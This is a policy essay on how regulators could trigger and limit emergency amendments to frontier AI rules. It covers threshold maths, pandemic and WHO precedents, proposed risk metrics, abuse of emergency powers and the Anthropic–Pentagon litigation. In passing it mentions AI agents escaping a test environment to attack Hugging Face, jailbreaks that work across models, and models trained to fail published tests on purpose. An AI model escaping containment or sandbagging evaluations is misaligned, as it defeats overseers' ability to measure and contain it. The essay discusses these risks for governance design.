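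The number of software flaws recorded depends heavily on how hard people look for them. If defenders use AI to find and fix 50,000 obscure flaws before any attacker notices them, the recorded total will double even though software has become safer. The number of flaws that attackers exploit is therefore a better trigger for changing a rule than the number recorded.

Reports of attacks need to be read with similar care. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, it described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, according to CyberScoop. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. These findings mainly support enforcing existing security duties more strictly and shortening patch deadlines where attackers now move faster than the rules allow for. The case for amending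 rules on frontier models would be much stronger if attacks began to succeed against organisations that had followed good practice.

### Penalties and protection for those who report

A company deciding whether to report an incident will probably compare the cost of reporting with the risk of being caught hiding it. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If a company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most $100,000, which may be less than its lawyers would charge to handle the report. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual sales, so a company with $50 billion in sales and the same chance of being caught would face an expected fine of up to $150 million.

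Large fines for failing to report an incident work only if someone might discover it. They can also make companies less willing to look for problems or invite outsiders in. METR says that while preparing its report on OpenAI, it worried that the report might discourage developers from bringing in outside researchers after future incidents. It says this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. The White House also worried about discouraging reports after its harsh response to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications.

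Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not protect the company from a fine for the underlying conduct. LawAI suggests going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's. In the United States, NASA collects pilots' reports and removes their names. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation, but not for a deliberate one, a crime or an accident.

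AI developers are harder to protect in this way because there are so few of them. Removing OpenAI's name from a report about 1,200 agents would have concealed the company's identity only briefly. Complete immunity would also be unfair to victims and reward a company that took reckless risks and then reported promptly.

A better compromise would be to bar regulators from using a company's prompt and complete incident report as evidence for a fine, unless the company had acted recklessly or deliberately. Victims could still sue, and officials could still order the company to fix the problem. Hiding an incident would carry a much larger penalty than the incident itself. Officials should still be able to use any report as grounds for amending the general rule, since they can amend it without deciding who was at fault.

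## Setting the trigger: thresholds, errors and graded responses

A test result or an incident report rarely proves that a model is dangerous, so officials have to decide how likely a danger must be before they act on it. The right threshold depends on how burdensome the response would be and how much harm it would prevent.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Call the probability of a serious danger p and the loss it would cause L. A measure that prevents a share r of that loss saves p × r × L on average. If the measure costs C, it is worth taking when

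p > C/(rL)

C should include developers' expenses, the harm to people who lose access to a useful model, and the trust officials lose after a false alarm.

Suppose, using invented figures in units of $100 million, that attacks on water plants with models like Alder's would cause a loss of 50. A temporary duty to check customers' identities would prevent 40% of that loss, so rL is 20. The duty costs 1, so its threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A limit on releasing such models would cost a further 6 and prevent a further 20 of loss, so its threshold is 6/20, or 30%. Officials should judge the stricter measure only on what it adds, because the extra cost would be wasted if it prevented only the same 20 of loss as the identity check.

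Before the university team's test, officials think there is a 1% chance that a model like Alder's can take over a water plant. The test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false positive for 5% of those that don't. Of 1,000 such models, 10 would have the ability, and the test would flag 8 of them, along with about 50 of the other 990. Only 8 of the roughly 58 flagged models would have the ability, so a positive result raises the probability from 1% to about 14%.

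Odds make it easier to add a second signal. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a result occurs when the danger is real than when it isn't. For the first test it is 80/5, or 16. If a second, independent signal has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become

(1/99) × 16 × 4 = 64/99

The probability is 64/163, or about 39%. The first result alone justifies the identity check, and the two results together also justify the limit on release.

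At 14%, about six in seven such duties would prove unnecessary. A 5% threshold allows up to 19 false alarms for each real danger. That is worth accepting if the estimates are right, but officials would need to explain it beforehand, because a run of false alarms will look like incompetence.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The second signal deserves full weight only if the second team's errors are independent of the first team's. Suppose the second team would normally flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, which gives the likelihood ratio of 4. If both teams use the same flawed simulation of a water plant, the second team might wrongly flag 60% of the harmless models that the first team flagged. The likelihood ratio then falls to 80/60, or 1.3, and the probability reaches only about 18%, which no longer justifies limiting release. If the second team just reran the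 first team's program, the probability might stay at 14%. A regulator should ask whether the second team built its own simulation.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If officials had begun at 0.1%, the first test would have raised the probability to only 1.6%, too low for either measure. If they had begun at 5%, it would have reached 46%, enough for both. Two officials can therefore accept the same test and still disagree about what to do. They can't settle that disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to find which number they disagree about.

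Officials can also wait for more evidence. If a second team needs three days to repeat the test and an attack in those three days is unlikely, waiting adds little risk. Waiting is much riskier if a developer is about to publish a model's weights. Once anyone can run a copy, an identity check might prevent only 5% of the loss instead of 40%, and its threshold would rise from 5% to 40%.

### An automatic trigger: the pandemic bonds

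Officials could write the threshold into law so that crossing it starts the measure automatically. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan write in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that the main advantages of such triggers are speed and protection from the political pressure that builds once a crisis begins. They want a trigger to be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed beforehand.

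The World Bank's pandemic bonds show what can happen when a trigger is fairly complicated. Donors had been slow to pay for the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so in 2017 the Bank arranged up to $425 million of insurance for the poorest countries. Part of it came from bonds whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak met set criteria. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to have started at least 12 weeks earlier and caused 250 deaths in the countries the Bank serves, with at least 20 in each of two or more countries. A private company also had to calculate that cases were growing exponentially.

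The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The company did not report that the outbreak met every condition until 17 April, 11 weeks later. The company's growth calculation alone needed two weeks of data. The Bank finished transferring the $196 million at the end of September. The Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, which suggests the trigger was early for them. But many of these countries could not test many people, so reported cases are weak evidence of how far the virus had spread.

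The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, although the trade publication GlobalCapital reported that it had killed 2,169 people. A payout required 20 deaths in a neighbouring country, and Uganda recorded only a few, according to the Center for Global Development. Madhav and colleagues reply that the Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics that cross borders, so critics should have objected to that purpose and not to the trigger. The scheme's separate cash fund, which paid out at a committee's discretion instead of on an automatic trigger, contributed $50 million to the response.

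An AI rule could repeat this mistake. It is reasonable to require evidence that two developers' models share an ability before binding the whole industry, but this condition resembles the bonds' requirement for deaths in a second country. If the regulator cannot test Birch's model, the condition may go unmet even though the model has the ability.

### Expert judgement with one alarm level

WHO's emergency declarations depend on the judgement of its Director-General, who first takes advice from a committee of experts. Until September 2025, the International Health Regulations allowed only two choices, an emergency or no emergency.

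WHO's emergency committee met on 23 January 2020, when China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, given the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature", while others disagreed, according to the committee's statement (WHO 2020). The committee asked for an intermediate level of alert. A week later it again suggested exploring an intermediate level, according to WHO, but this time the Director-General declared an emergency.

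Governments eventually added a level, but they put it above the existing one. The amended regulations came into force on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*) and let the Director-General declare a "pandemic emergency" for the most serious infectious threats. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, defend this choice, arguing that a lower alert would achieve little because WHO already publishes early warnings and the main problem is that too few governments are willing to commit money. They also cite a review which found that most countries substantially increased their response only after the Director-General called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. This is some evidence that a stronger word gets more attention, but infections were also rising quickly that month, so many governments might have acted anyway.

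The new system was first used in May 2026, during an outbreak of a rare Ebola virus with no approved vaccine. The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only eight confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo and two in Uganda, along with 246 suspected cases. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested the outbreak was much larger. The Director-General declared an international emergency on 17 May but not a pandemic emergency. He said in a briefing three days later that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the committee (WHO (2026)). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both decisions.

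Having a higher level in reserve may have made it easier to act on so little data, though one case cannot prove it. Uganda had one confirmed death at the time, so a trigger like that of the pandemic bonds would have been far from met. But judgement can be inconsistent, and Madhav and colleagues cite research showing that WHO's committees have applied the criteria for an emergency unevenly across outbreaks.

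Some AI frameworks already use grades. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in which a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on development or release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should define risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached. These grades guide a company's decisions about its own models. A regulator would need similar grades for duties that apply to every developer, and each grade should require something different. Otherwise an AI alert would have the weakness that Zhang and Guo see in a lower health alert.

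### Guided discretion and Mehta's proposal

Under guided discretion, when an indicator crosses a published level, officials must either act or explain publicly why they will not. Bank regulators adopted this approach after the 2008 financial crisis. They watch how far the ratio of private debt to national income has risen above its long-run trend. A large gap may mean that lending has become reckless, so regulators consider making banks hold more capital. They keep the final decision because debt can also grow for harmless reasons.

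In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a similar system for the models that AI companies use internally, which are often more capable than those they sell. A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security failures and pass them to expert groups that had planned their responses beforehand. Three metrics would determine how strictly a company must control each model. The table applies them to Mehta's hypothetical research agent.

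| Metric | What it measures | Agent's score | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Training computation × autonomy × reach, with the last two on a scale from 0 to 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Hours that experts spent attacking the model, weighted for their independence and access | 588 | At least 1,000 |
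| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The coordinator uses the upper end of each range for the agent's autonomy and reach because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do. The best estimates, 0.70 and 0.15, would put its compute-at-risk at 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier. The red-team score is low because 1,200 of the 1,680 hours came from the company's own staff, whose hours count for less. Because all three scores are on the wrong side of the threshold, the agent could no longer write to the company's production software until an independent audit, and the company could not give it more users or tools.

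A fourth measure, the Capability Surge Index, covers the whole industry. It tracks how fast the leading companies' combined compute-at-risk is rising over weeks to a few quarters. It also includes scores on standard tests of AI agents and any dangerous-capability thresholds that models have crossed. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index, tightening controls during a surge and relaxing them in calmer periods, but would keep the final decision.

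Averages over several months react slowly to a sudden jump, so Mehta adds hybrid triggers. The averages set the basic level of control, but a model that crosses a threshold on a dangerous-capability test faces tighter controls at once. The coordinator also looks for signs of a shared problem, such as the same jailbreak working on two companies' models, which is the kind of evidence an emergency amendment needs.

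Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting form at least once a year and making an emergency revision when a new kind of risk appears, such as an agent that copies itself out of its developer's systems. This would be a modest emergency amendment if reporting were compulsory, but Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot and sets no deadline for an emergency revision.

Nobody has calibrated these thresholds. Mehta calls them illustrative and presents no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that a model with a high score is more likely to cause harm. The comparison with banking is also weak in places. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, and market prices reflect investors' views of its risks, but AI capability has no equivalent of either. No one could rescue the public from an AI disaster the way a central bank can rescue banks with loans. Mehta acknowledges that precise-looking ratios could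 give false assurance, and wants pilot exercises to test them.

Another problem with compute-at-risk is that it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far. If every leading model became twice as autonomous, none of their autonomy scores would rise, and the index would have to register the change through its other inputs. Reach is also hard to score. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have scored close to zero before they escaped, because their test environment was supposed to be sealed. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for very capable models to cover such cases, but the right minimum is unknown.

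### Gaming and missing data

Developers will try to stay on the side of any threshold with lighter requirements, as banks have. Banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, and some chose favourable assumptions. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, with auditors checking how companies apply them. Companies would publish the standard score next to their own so that everyone could see the difference.

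Red-team hours would be easy to inflate. The company in Mehta's example needs another 412 weighted hours to reach 1,000. Each hour of testing by its own staff counts as 0.3, so about 1,400 more hours of internal testing would meet the requirement even if the staff repeated old attacks and learned nothing. Mehta recommends discounting repeated work. Requiring a minimum number of hours from outsiders would also help.

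Transparency makes some kinds of gaming easier. If a regulator publishes the exact tasks in a hacking test, developers can train a model to fail them while leaving its other hacking abilities intact. The regulator could publish the ability and the success rate that would trigger a response, but keep the tasks secret and change them regularly. The regulator also needs its own sources of evidence. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can lead to enforcement, and so argues that the threshold for a review should not depend on what they volunteer.

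Missing data should never count as zero. The pandemic bonds relied on recorded deaths, which put countries with few laboratories at a disadvantage. For AI, the right response depends on why the data are missing. If Alder knows which tools its model can use and won't say, the regulator should assume the upper end of the plausible range, as Mehta proposes. If nobody has measured an ability, the regulator should order a quick test instead, because it would otherwise punish Alder for a gap it did not create.

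Officials can find some faults in a trigger before they adopt it. Madhav and colleagues recommend trying a draft on past events, including ones that should not set it off, and then on invented scenarios. The events of 2026 are a reasonable first set. A good trigger would have started a review after Mythos Preview's test results in April and after the attack on Hugging Face in July. On the public evidence, it would not have limited the release of Fable 5 in June. But a trigger fitted too closely to recent events may miss the next one. A trigger written in August to detect escaping agents, for example, would have missed the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later in the year.

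### Four levels of response

The less burdensome a response is, the more automatic its trigger can be. A needless review wastes only a few days' work, so reviews can begin without anyone's approval. More burdensome responses need guided discretion. Once the evidence listed in the table exists, officials should have a short deadline to act or publish their reasons for not acting, leaving out details that would help attackers. They should be able to skip a level if a danger is developing quickly.

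Officials can also use the decision rule to decide when to lift restrictions. In the invented example, two positive signals had raised the probability that the model is dangerous to 39%. Suppose another independent test, as accurate as the first, finds nothing. A negative result occurs for 20% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 20/95, or 0.21. The probability falls to about 12%, and officials should then lift the limit on release but keep the identity check. A second negative result would bring the probability below 3%, and officials should then end the identity check too.

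The threshold for limiting release would also rise if an open model gained the same ability, because the limit would then prevent less harm.

| Response | Evidence needed to begin | How it begins | Evidence needed to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | A model's first complete success at a dangerous task, a serious escape from a test environment, or credible evidence of a danger that no rule covers | Automatically | Enough to choose another response or none, by a fixed deadline |
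| Reporting duty | A credible finding or incident of a kind that developers need not report | Officials act or explain | Reports add nothing useful over a set period, or a permanent rule replaces the duty |
| Temporary safeguard | A second team repeats the finding independently, at least two developers' models have the ability or soon will, and the safeguard works in tests | Officials act or explain | New independent tests find no danger, the safeguard fails in practice, or the ability is freely available elsewhere |
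| Limit on release | The same evidence of a shared ability, a strong likelihood of severe harm that nobody could reverse, and proof that no lighter safeguard is enough | A senior official acts or explains | For one developer, an outside tester confirms that its safeguard works; for all, the danger proves smaller or the limit no longer reduces it |

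## How emergency powers are abused and what limits them

Even a well-designed trigger depends on officials judging honestly whether the evidence meets it. Governments have invoked emergency powers out of habit, kept them for decades, extended them to new purposes and used them against critics.

### Routine use

US agencies often use the good cause exception, though it is meant for unusual cases. In December 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on rules published from 2003 to 2010. Agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal. They cited good cause for 77% of the major rules issued this way, or more than a quarter of all major rules.

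The figures don't show how often agencies abused the exception, because some of these rules were uncontroversial and sometimes Congress had set a deadline that left no time for consultation. The way agencies handled comments afterwards is more worrying. They invited comments on 77 of the 123 major rules in GAO's sample that they had issued without a proposal, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those 77. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

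The good-cause exception can also be used to remove protections. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, and to use the exception to skip consultation where they could. The rationale was that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest. But an agency can be wrong about what is unlawful, and consultation is one way to catch that mistake.

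### Endless renewal

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it by issuing a short notice. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and more than 40 emergencies were in force in 2025. Many of them support sanctions that Congress probably wants to keep, so their duration alone doesn't prove abuse. But the annual sunset has done little to make presidents reconsider whether an emergency should continue.

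Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without presenting its vote to the president, who may veto it. Congress therefore needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency against a president's wishes. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him.

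Shorter time limits can fail too. In May 2025 the Energy Department used an emergency power over electricity supply to keep a Michigan coal plant running, eight days before it was due to close. The order could last only 90 days, so the department issued new ones in August and November.

### Stretched authority

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. According to the American Society of International Law, the rates reached 25% on imports from Canada and Mexico and 145% on some Chinese goods, with a baseline of 10% for every trading partner. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. By relying on it, the administration avoided the limits on a much narrower power that Congress had passed for trade deficits in 1974,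 which caps the tariff at 15% and ends it after 150 days unless Congress extends it.

The Supreme Court held on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). As in the OSHA vaccination case, the Court based its decision on what Congress had authorised, not on whether the emergency was real. The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach this result, so the case supports that doctrine less than the vote suggests.

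Two lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. ANI's *US Refunds $100B in Invalidated Trump Tariffs, CBP Reveals* (2026) puts the total collected at $166 billion, of which the government had refunded about $100 billion by early August. The refunds go to importers. Customers who paid higher prices have received nothing, according to Balls & Strikes' *The Supreme Court Blocked Trump’s Tariffs, But Americans Are Still Paying* (2026). A wrongful restriction on an AI model would be even harder to put right, because a court can't bring back the customers a developer lost to competitors while the restriction was in force.

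### Punishing a critic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

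The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations to carry out. Officials also feared that a supplier who objected to an operation might make its software fail partway through. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

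On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. Formal supply chain risk designations under two statutes followed within days.

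Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) finds that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model the Pentagon was already using, and it conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and told it that they were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

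A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second statute 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

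The two rulings concern different laws, so both could stand. The Pentagon may choose its suppliers and has good reason to buy elsewhere when a company refuses its terms, but that refusal is a poor reason to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. The designation that survived is narrower, because contractors may still use Claude for other customers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in April. Even so, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the next supplier must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

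Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

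### Incumbents and weakened safeguards

Companies can use an emergency to get rules that suit them. In April 2020, as COVID-19 spread through American meat plants, President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act to keep them open. Two years later a House subcommittee reported that lawyers at Tyson Foods, one of the largest meat companies, had drafted a proposed order that resembled the final one. The subcommittee also found little basis for the industry's warnings of a meat shortage. The companies wanted protection from lawsuits by sick workers and from local health officials who were closing plants, and the order that served them also weakened a safeguard.

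There is less evidence of such behaviour in AI. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that the June order against Anthropic began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. That competitor, Amazon, is also an investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, so its motives are unclear. Rasser's stronger point is that nobody outside the negotiations could check the claim. The Center for American Progress describes how a president could abuse secret decisions, for instance by blocking one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested, but it doesn't allege that this has happened.

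### Strict limits or deference

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, accepts that a government must be able to act at once after an attack, but he wants emergency powers to become steadily harder to extend. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposes letting the executive act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then extend the emergency for two months by a simple majority, for two more with 60% of the votes, and for another two with 70%. Every extension after that would need 80%, so 21 members of a 100-member house could end the emergency. Ackerman thinks a simple majority would keep renewing emergencies because few politicians want to seem soft on a threat. But a small minority could also end a measure that is still needed, or demand concessions in return for its votes.

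In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue for deference to the executive in emergencies. They reason that the executive has more information than judges or legislators and acts faster, so a court that overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. They doubt that officials panic more than judges do, or that emergency powers usually become permanent. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents far more than statutes do. The history of the National Emergencies Act supports this last claim. The tariff case is evidence against it, because a court applying a statute stopped a policy that the president badly wanted to keep.

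Their argument that the government has better information is also weaker for AI than for terrorism. The government may know more than anyone else about an enemy's plans, but developers and outside testers often know more about a model. The Pentagon warned in its memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during combat, and Judge Lin found that the company could easily have corrected this if officials had asked. Deferring to the government makes more sense when the evidence comes from intelligence, such as intercepted plans to use a particular model to attack water plants.

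Cross-country research gives little support for broad emergency powers. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt note that about nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. They found that the more power these provisions give the executive, the more people die in natural disasters of similar severity. They also found that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

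Neither result proves that the powers caused the harm. Countries with fragile institutions may write broader emergency provisions and also handle floods badly, and the crisis that prompts a state of emergency can itself damage a democracy. A temporary rule on AI testing is also far milder than a state of emergency. But if generous powers saved many lives, some sign of it should appear in the disaster data. Strict limits therefore seem the better starting point, as long as they allow free action in the first few days.

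### Findings, separation and scope

A published written finding makes it harder for officials to invent their reasons later. Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's memo with what officials had said at the time, and the comparison undermined the memo. Courts sometimes reject a false reason outright. Just Security cites the 2019 dispute over a census citizenship question, in which the Supreme Court decided that the commerce secretary's rationale "seems to have been contrived". But a competent lawyer can write a plausible finding for almost any decision. An AI regulator's finding should therefore give the test conditions and state what result would change its conclusion, so that an outside expert can check it.

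An official who both declares the emergency and uses the resulting powers has little reason to be careful about the declaration. Rasser would give the technical judgement to an independent agency built on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. The centre could not do this job now because it has only about 30 staff and the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Separating these roles also achieves little if one president can dismiss everyone involved, a power that Trump has claimed over independent agencies.

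A narrow scope limits the damage a bad decision can do, but how narrow it is depends on how courts read the statute. The statute the D.C. Circuit applied covers people who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" as covering any skilful control, including Anthropic's open enforcement of its contract. Judge Henderson thought the neighbouring words limited it to hostile and deceptive acts. A legislature that wants to protect honest disagreement should write that protection into the statute.

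In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado suggests another limit on scope, which would require the government to show, before restricting a model, that the same ability is not already available in open or foreign models. Checking every foreign model takes time, so this condition could become an excuse for delay. A quick test of the leading ones should be enough.

### Expiry and renewal

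A sunset clause ends measures that officials have forgotten or no longer care about, but it does little to stop an official who wants to keep one, as the coal plant orders suggest. Requiring new evidence for each renewal helps, because the agency must check whether the danger still exists. But officials can describe old facts in new words, and sometimes there is no new evidence because the rule is working. A regulator should be able to renew a rule by showing that new models still have the dangerous ability, even if nobody has used it.

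South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version of Ackerman's ladder. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension, of up to three months, needs an ordinary majority, and later extensions need 60%. The US Congress would find this hard to copy in a statute, because a later Congress could repeal the 60% requirement by a simple majority. Rising majorities would work better on an expert board, whose voting rules Congress can set by law.

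### Courts and secret evidence

Fast review matters because a measure can do most of its damage before a final judgment, which took about a year in the tariff case. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse to pause the designation and more than six months from the start of the case to decide it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. Judge Lin had blocked the broader measures with a preliminary injunction while her case continued. A statute should therefore set a short deadline for deciding whether to suspend a measure and allow more time for the full case. Even fast review will offer little protection if judges defer heavily to the government.

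Some evidence about AI dangers must stay secret. A judge can read it privately, but she is unlikely to notice a technical error without help from the other side. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. They normally cannot discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it, so they may miss an answer that any of the party's engineers could give. A court hearing AI cases would also need technical experts with security clearance. Officials also tend to claim more secrecy than they need. For example, the Pentagon gave Anthropic no advance notice of its evidence, then filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

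### Legislators and auditors

Reports to legislators can expose a weak case for an emergency measure, but they help only if someone acts on them. The National Emergencies Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. The Center for American Progress proposes letting Congress override restrictions on AI models. Because of *Chadha*, the president could veto an override, so overrides would rarely succeed. Making an emergency measure lapse unless legislators or a board vote to keep it is more effective, because inaction then ends it.

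An audit can show whether the test results held up and whether the safeguard worked, and officials who expect one may keep better records, but it comes too late to help the first company a bad rule harms. Rasser suggests review by the GAO, and that the agency expire unless Congress renews it. The threat of expiry would give the audit some force, although Congress might be reluctant to let the agency expire while AI was still dangerous.

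### Free speech and due process

A restriction on AI can violate the Constitution even if Congress has clearly authorized it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed a licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated his source code, but not the version that only a machine reads, as a way of communicating ideas to other people. The ruling does not bind later courts, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment protects what people write with a model's help. A rule on securing weights is therefore more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that forbids certain answers.

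Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens. To classify AI research, the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The National Security Agency reportedly requested a pause in cryptography research, and a compulsory pause of that kind would probably face the same test. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a requirement that models be approved before release. The closest precedent may be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt court review, and put the burden of proof on the censor.

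Due process generally requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before taking away something important. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of error and the burden of extra steps. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled in favour of Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. According to Judge Lin's order, the ruling requires officials to first disclose their unclassified evidence and accept a written reply, unless they show a specific need for urgency.

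She found no such need in Anthropic's case. The D.C. Circuit panel disagreed, ruling that the need to move quickly justified holding the hearing afterwards. It also treated any breach of the statute's notice requirement as harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind. This reasoning is unconvincing. The Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably have waited a few days for a reply. An official is also less likely to reverse a decision after announcing it.

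Due process is a weaker limit on emergency amendments because courts, since *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), have not required individual hearings for rules that apply to many people. An official who wants to hurt one company could therefore avoid a hearing by writing a nominally general rule that only that company fails to meet. A statute on temporary rules needs to forbid targeting a company this way.

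### A model clause

A clause for temporary changes to an AI rule might read as follows:

1. An independent board of seven experts may find, by at least four votes, that an AI ability could cause deaths or major damage before the ordinary procedure could produce a rule. At least two developers' models must have the ability or be likely to have it by then.
2. Before the vote, a team with no ties to the original source must repeat the evidence. The board must publish who supplied that evidence and what they could gain from a rule.
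3. Within three days of the finding, the regulator must issue a temporary rule for all frontier developers or explain why not.
4. The rule may require tests, reports or a safeguard against the named ability. It must state the result to achieve, restrict developers no more than necessary, and not single out a company or penalise anyone's opinions.
5. The regulator must publish the finding with the rule. It may withhold details that would help attackers, but it must show them to the court, to the developers' cleared lawyers and experts, and to the responsible legislative committees.
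6. The rule takes effect on publication. The public has 30 days to comment, and the regulator has another 30 to answer and correct mistakes.
7. The rule lapses after 90 days. The board may renew it twice, for 90 days each time, on new evidence and by five votes and then six. After that, only an ordinary rule or a new statute can continue it.
8. Anyone the rule affects may sue immediately. The court must decide within 14 days whether to suspend the rule, which stays in force until then.
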